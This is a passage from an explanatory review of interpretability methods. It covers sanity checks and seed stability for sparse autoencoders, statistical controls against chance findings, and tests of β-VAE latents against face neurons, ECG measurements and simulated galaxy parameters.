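The directions have changed, but the same sparse list z still describes the data, so an SAE may be able to find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

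A random network can contain a direction that indicates the word "tasks", so the descriptions of these latents can be correct. But a high score is not evidence of a learned feature. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different words but still had accurate descriptions. Latents in the randomized networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The control therefore casts more doubt on a latent for a single word than on one that responds to an idea expressed in many different words.

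### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the SAE random instead of randomizing the language model. They compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder weights, and a third could adjust its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

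The third version did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. Its average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90, and it was at least as good at changing one fact about a subject without changing others. But its restriction still allows considerable learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can turn until the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6.

The stricter versions give more mixed results. With fixed random directions, the share of variance that one SAE design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another design's score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. However, the best latent for detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, had an accuracy of 0.70 with either trained or random directions, and 0.65 with a random encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some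 will match a concept by chance. Finding a good detector is therefore weak evidence that training the SAE isolated the concept.

They also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, an SAE design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features. A related design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well even when most of its latents don't match the features that the data was made from.

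### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This threshold is demanding, since in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

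Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training nine SAEs on Pythia left fewer latents unmatched, but about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. A good description therefore doesn't mean a latent will reappear, although latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average.

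*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller SAEs and a different design, the standard ReLU type, which penalizes total activation. In their tests, larger SAEs had less overlap between seeds, and ReLU SAEs had more overlap than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token.

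Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents recur. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each latent's direction in the other 95, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE designs:

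| SAE design | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| BatchTopK, with a limit for each batch of tokens | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 |
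| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

In this comparison, the designs with more stable latents reconstructed the activations less accurately. Stability also differs from correctness, since TopK was the least stable design here but recovered the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

#### Why latents disappear

Too little training is part of the explanation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, and description scores showed no steady trend, so neither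 measure would have shown how much the latents were still changing. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation. Different runs may find the same small region of activation space but choose different axes within it, as with the two descriptions of the rectangles. Their unstable latents lay mostly in such a region, which was similar from run to run. To test whether this could cause instability, they made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group in nearly every run, but a latent for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared regions can produce unstable latents, though not that all unstable latents in language models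 arise this way.

In GPT-2, removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

The same study combined the two controls by repeatedly training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still had high description scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Repeated training therefore revealed a problem that someone relying on description scores could overlook.

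However, recurrence is limited evidence. All runs may learn the same wrong axes, just as VAEs could consistently learn the size and aspect ratio of the metal plates. And because every SAE in these experiments used the same language model, recurrence doesn't show that a newly trained language model would represent the feature in the same way. The language model's seed can matter too, as seeds did for Locatello and colleagues' VAEs.

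### Latents that divide and combine

An SAE's latents also depend on how many the researcher chooses to have. A latent in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters. They asked whether some size gives a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further.

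To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents that information, so adding the latent counts it twice. In that case, they swapped the latent in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead.

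The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", with no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE. When this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than usual in the smallest SAE and 0.29 higher in the larger one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. Reconstruction kept improving up to the largest size, so there was no sign that any size gave a complete list of features.

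Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose the data contain three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, so only one activates. The sparsity penalty favors this, just as it favors a separate latent for espresso. A "blue square" latent is easy to name and would probably steer well, even if the model represents color and shape separately.

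To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 units. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's parts chose the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

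The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts describe the latents incompletely. Its size is also a choice, and its units may be divisible too. The results are good evidence that many latents are not basic units, but they don't show what the basic units are or whether any exist. In practice, the best size depends on the task. Someone who wants to detect Einstein may prefer the combined latent, while someone studying how the model connects Einstein with Germany may need the parts.

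### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should state what they are estimating, name a rival hypothesis that could produce the same result, and report the uncertainty. A natural rival is that a network with random weights would give an equally good result. To test it, researchers apply the whole method to B randomized networks and compare their scores T<sub>b</sub> with the trained network's score T:

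$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In one example, researchers trained classifiers to detect the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. All the classifiers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those trained on the layers of 100 randomized copies of BERT. The words of a review already indicate its sentiment, and enough of this information survives random layers for a classifier to use it. The classifiers' accuracy was therefore not good evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, though it may have. When the task was to identify parts of speech, classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers did beat those trained on the randomized copies.

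The choice of control determines what the test can show. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the match with the concept could be due to chance. Randomly rotating a layer tests whether its original axes are special. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a similar baseline for neurons.

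More data cannot remove every kind of uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. One explanation mentions only A and another only B, and both predict the output perfectly. No number of ordinary inputs can separate the two explanations, so an honest report would include both. Switching on A while the input is off rules out the B-only explanation, which wrongly predicts that the output will stay off.

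### Choosing the best of 10,000 units

Suppose someone searches a language model for a "complaint" neuron. They run 200 reviews through the model, half of them complaints, and measure how strongly each of 10,000 neurons correlates with the complaint labels. The strongest correlation is 0.30.

For a neuron chosen in advance, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance only about once in 60,000 attempts. But the search gave chance 10,000 opportunities. If the neurons were independent of each other and unrelated to complaints, the probability that at least one would do this well is

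$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{60{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.15.$$

About 500 of the neurons would pass the usual 5% test, and the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.28. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of neurons, which raises the required correlation from 0.14 to about 0.32, so the neuron with 0.30 would fail. Real neurons are not independent, so this correction may be too strict. Shuffling the labels many times and repeating the search each time gives a fairer threshold.

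One can also test the chosen neuron on 200 new reviews. If its correlation there is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.38, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some decline is normal even for a real match, because the search favors neurons whose first correlation was high partly by chance.

The neuron's score could still come from the input. A random network might have a neuron that responds to "refund", a common word in complaints. The researcher therefore repeats the whole procedure on 100 randomized copies of the model, including the search through 10,000 neurons, and compares the results on the new reviews. Testing one arbitrary neuron in each copy would be unfair, because the trained model's neuron was the best of 10,000. If the chosen neuron scores at least 0.25 in 30 of the copies, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the match is poor evidence of a learned feature. If none do, p is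 about 0.01.

If the 10,000 units are SAE latents, the researcher should also retrain the SAE with several seeds and repeat the search. If the best latents point in nearly the same direction each time, that is evidence that the direction is not an accident of one run. If they point in different directions but detect complaints equally well, the model's activations contain information about complaints, but there is little reason to call any one latent the complaint unit.

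## Readings checked against measurements from outside the model

Controls can show that a unit reflects something learned, but not what it represents. To identify that, researchers can compare the unit with something measured without the model, such as a patient's heart rate. For toy data, they can use the stored factor values of synthetic images, and for the gene lists of a linear decoder, they can use biologists' knowledge of genes.

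A match between a unit and an outside measurement is stronger evidence for the unit's reading if the researchers chose the pair in advance and measured the named property itself instead of something that usually accompanies it.

### Face variables and neurons in the macaque brain

The macaque's inferotemporal cortex contains patches of neurons that respond mainly to faces. Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared β-VAE latent variables with 159 neurons in one such patch (*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, 2021). The recordings came from an earlier study, in which two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces while electrodes measured each neuron's electrical spikes.

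The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the faces, using 40 values of β and ten random seeds for each. They kept the 51 models whose latent variables recurred most reliably across seeds. This selection required no labels or neural data.

#### Scoring a one-to-one match

For each neuron, a regression predicted the response to every face from all of a model's latent variables. The score is the completeness part of DCI, with neurons in place of known factors. It applies the entropy formula from DCI disentanglement to each latent variable's share of the neuron's regression weights, so it measures how concentrated the weights are on one variable.

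A neuron that depends on a single variable scores 1. With ten variables, a neuron that depends equally on two of them scores 1 − log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.70, and one that depends equally on all ten scores 0. The model's overall score is an average that gives little weight to neurons the variables can't predict.

The β-VAEs scored higher than every rival:

- an ordinary VAE and an ordinary autoencoder
- principal and independent component analysis
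- two networks trained to recognize people
- the active appearance model, a standard account of these neurons that requires people to mark 80 landmarks on every face

The latent variables also predicted the whole population about as well as small groups of the real neurons did. Replacing the neurons with random mixtures of neurons sharply lowered the scores. The latent variables therefore matched individual neurons better than they matched arbitrary combinations of neurons, which a test of information alone could not have shown.

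However, the score barely reflects what the model misses. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single latent variable that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the active appearance model together. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their variables cover only some of the ways faces differ, and attribute this partly to the small number of training images.

#### Faces from 12 neurons

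In a second test, the researchers paired every latent variable with a different neuron, choosing the pairs with the strongest correlations overall. They fitted a regression to predict each variable from its paired neuron. Then they used the neurons' responses to 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the models had not to predict the latent variables, and passed the predictions to the decoder.

The best β-VAE needed 12 neurons to produce recognizable faces, while the ordinary VAE needed 27 and the autoencoder 30. When 300 people ranked the reconstructions of 57 of the faces, there was no clear difference between the rankings of the β-VAE and the VAE, but the autoencoder's rankings differed significantly from both.

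The pairing came from a search, but the test used new faces, on which accidental matches would have tended to fail. A decoder trained on faces can make even a poor code look like a face, so the pictures are less informative than the predicted variables they were decoded from. The β-VAE's predicted variables were also closer to the true ones than those of any other model.

#### What the neurons say about the names

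The neural score does not involve names. To test the names, Higgins and colleagues showed traversals of 11 latent variables to another 300 people, who chose from 16 labels and "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across variables. People often split between related labels, such as gender and hair length, or age and hair density.

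The paper describes one neuron as sensitive to gender because a latent variable named "gender" predicts its responses. But if the variable and the neuron both followed the same mixture of gender and hair length, they would match perfectly and the name would still be wrong. Comparing the neuron's responses to men and women with similar hair would test the name. The "smile" neuron needs a similar check, since the researchers used only photographs without strong facial expressions.

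The match is therefore good evidence that the β-VAE's axes are not arbitrary, but much weaker evidence that their labels are right. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, extended the approach to people. Human raters could interpret most of their model's latent variables, and the variables predicted fMRI responses well. But fMRI measures the combined activity of many neurons, so it can't test whether a latent variable matches a single neuron.

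### Heartbeats in 21 factors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors already measure many ECG features, so ECGs are good for testing the names given to a model's latent variables, or factors. In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) trained a β-VAE with 32 factors on 1.1 million ECGs from about 251,000 patients in Utrecht, using one typical beat from each recording. Judging by the traversals, the model used 21 of the factors.

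To show clinicians what a factor does, the researchers set all factors to zero, which gives an average beat, and then varied one factor from −5 to 5. They overlaid the resulting beats, with red for high values and blue for low ones, and put an interactive version online. The most extreme beats are well outside the natural range, since a standard normal variable falls beyond ±5 less than once in a million draws.

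The researchers interpreted the factors by comparing the drawings with standard measurements and diagnoses. Factor 10 had by far the closest match, correlating at 0.96 with heart rate, the property it is named for. Hospital software had computed the heart rates without the model. The researchers picked the best match among 32 factors, but chance could not produce such a strong correlation across more than a million recordings.

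The name "heart rate" correctly describes what factor 10 tracks, but moving the factor changes only the visible effects of heart rate on one beat. The model processes a single beat, so the factor can't make the rhythm faster. It changes signs of a fast rhythm within the beat, such as how short the recovery phase is and whether the tail of the previous beat is visible.

Other factors were hard to describe with a single name. Factors 6, 23 and 27 together represent the size of the P wave, the small bump produced by the upper chambers. Factor 30 is involved both in delays as the signal spreads through the lower chambers and in their recovery afterwards. The model represents Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome, in which the signal takes a shortcut to the lower chambers, by combining factors 8 and 12. QRS duration, a basic measurement of how long the signal takes to spread through the lower chambers,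 had a correlation of only −0.47 with its most closely correlated factor, which accounts for about 22% of its variation.

#### Predicting diagnoses and deaths

van de Leur and colleagues also used the factors to predict medical outcomes and compared them with a "black box" network trained directly on the beats. As with AxBench's detection scores, guessing would give 0.5:

| Task | ECG factors | Black-box network |
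|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG diagnoses, on average | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Weak pumping (ejection fraction below 35%) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The factors did much worse on the last two conditions, both of which affect the height of the main spike. The VAE did not always reconstruct that height correctly, so information about it was missing from the code.

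The good scores show that the factors together contain most of the medically useful information, but not that each factor is named correctly. For the diagnoses, the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the factors. An ordinary logistic regression would predict equally well from a rotated code in which every factor was a mixture of the original factors. For weak pumping and death, they used decision trees, and *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* warns that such complex, non-linear methods obscure what the factors mean.

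Correct names would still be useful, because they can reveal where a model might fail. The model for weak pumping relied partly on factors linked to a raised ST segment, a part of the beat that can rise during a heart attack. Patients with a raised ST segment are common in a large hospital but not in the general population, so the researchers warned that the model might work less well for screening.

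#### Do the readings hold up elsewhere?

Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025), in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, continued training the same model on ECGs from about 42,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The 2022 paper had already matched factors with measurements, so this time the pairs were known in advance:

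| Factor | Measurement | Utrecht patients | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Heart rate | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 8 | PR interval, the delay between upper and lower chambers | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 25 | QRS duration | −0.47 | −0.66 |
| 30 | QT interval, from the start of activation to the end of recovery | −0.52 | −0.70 |

All four pairs recurred, and three became stronger. The correlation between factor 10 and heart rate fell from 0.96 to 0.71, so the factor accounts for about half of the variation in heart rate in the second model, down from 92% in the first. The second model started from the weights of the first, so these results are evidence that the readings carry over to other people, but not that a model trained from scratch would find the same factors.

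The follow-up also casts doubt on the label "unused". The 11 factors that seemed to do nothing in the original traversals varied very little among the UK Biobank participants. Yet when Yeung and colleagues rescaled all the factors to the same spread, these 11 accounted for 73 of the 164 places in the genome that the study linked to the ECG. Two of them, factors 20 and 21, also helped predict deaths from cardiovascular disease. Some of this information may come from other factors, with which the 11 remained correlated, but a flat traversal was clearly poor evidence that the 11 carried no information.

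*Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* (Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate team's VAE, trained on over a million ECGs from a Boston hospital. The model used 20 of its 30 latent variables, close to the 21 in Utrecht, but the factors may not be the same. The team chose β partly by inspecting traversals, which favored factors that were easy to read. Used together, the factors were more strongly related to heart-ultrasound measurements than conventional ECG features were, which again is a result about the whole code.

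The first test at an outside hospital involved heart failure patients who received a pacemaker that coordinates the two sides of the heart. *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues, 2026) applied a formula based on the 21 factors, developed on Dutch patients, to 161 patients in Virginia. The formula predicted who would fail to improve with a score of 0.67, close to the 0.69 in the Dutch data. The usual criteria for a typical conduction fault scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that 87% of the Virginia patients met those criteria, so the criteria did little to distinguish between patients.

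The formula was fixed before the test, so this is a fair check of its predictions, though not of the factors' names. The team had also retrained the VAE, because the old version accepted beats from only one manufacturer's system. Factor 9 mainly concerned the recovery of the lower chambers in the 2022 model, but in the retrained one it describes a shift from a delay on the left side of the heart to a delay on the right. A reading of factor 9 therefore does not transfer from one trained model to another with the same design.

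### Galaxies with the answers supplied

Researchers can also build in a match during training instead of looking for one afterwards. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, did this with a VAE for 16,384 simulated galaxy images. Each image depends on five numbers, which the researchers call auxiliary variables: the galaxy's brightness, its radius, two components of shear (a distortion of its shape) and the amount of blur. Because these are simulator settings rather than measurements of real galaxies, their values are known exactly.

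The method reserves one latent variable for each number supplied and leaves the remaining variables free. The prior for a reserved variable has the supplied number u as its mean, instead of 0, and a variance of 1/n, instead of 1, where n is the number of training examples. If the encoder's mean for an image is μ, the parts of the Kullback–Leibler penalty that depend on it are

$$\text{ordinary: } \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2, \qquad \text{reserved: } \tfrac{n}{2}(\mu - u)^2.$$

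The researchers scaled all five numbers to lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples, an encoder that misses the radius by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 50, whereas in an ordinary VAE a mean 0.1 away from zero adds only 0.005 to the loss. Further terms lower the loss when each reserved variable correlates strongly with its own number and raise it when the variable correlates with the others.

The researchers then scored the result with correlations. For each supplied number, they divided its strongest correlation with any latent variable by the sum of its correlations with all of them, ignoring signs. If the radius has a correlation of 0.90 with one variable and 0.05 with each of two others, its score is 0.90. The averages below compare the method with β-VAE, which receives no such numbers, and with IDVAE, an earlier method that does:

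| Numbers supplied in training | β-VAE | IDVAE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Radius and shear | – | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Mostly the less important ones, such as blur | – | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Nearly all of this agreement results from training the unit to match the measurement, because the loss and the score favor the same pattern of correlations. A high score shows that the training succeeded and that the encoder can infer the radius from the image, but it is not independent evidence that a VAE learns radius as a natural factor. Without training on the measurement, the β-VAE, which scored 0.48, seems to have separated the factors much less well.

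Steering is a somewhat more independent test, because the added terms act on the encoder, while a traversal shows what the decoder does. Moving the variables for radius and shear changed the generated galaxies in the expected ways. The researchers also added noise to either the reserved or the free variables. When all five numbers were supplied, only noise in the reserved variables damaged the images. When the important numbers were missing, noise in the free variables did serious damage. The decoder therefore used the reserved variables as a group, though the experiment did not test them individually.

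Brightness provided an unplanned check when the researchers supplied only radius and shear, leaving the free variables to represent brightness. They did so collectively, with no single variable for it. The one-to-one readings therefore covered only the properties supplied in training. This is not a failure of the method's design, since it places no pressure on the free variables to separate. Ganguli and colleagues propose testing this deliberately by training the model without a candidate measurement and then checking whether any latent variable lines up with it.
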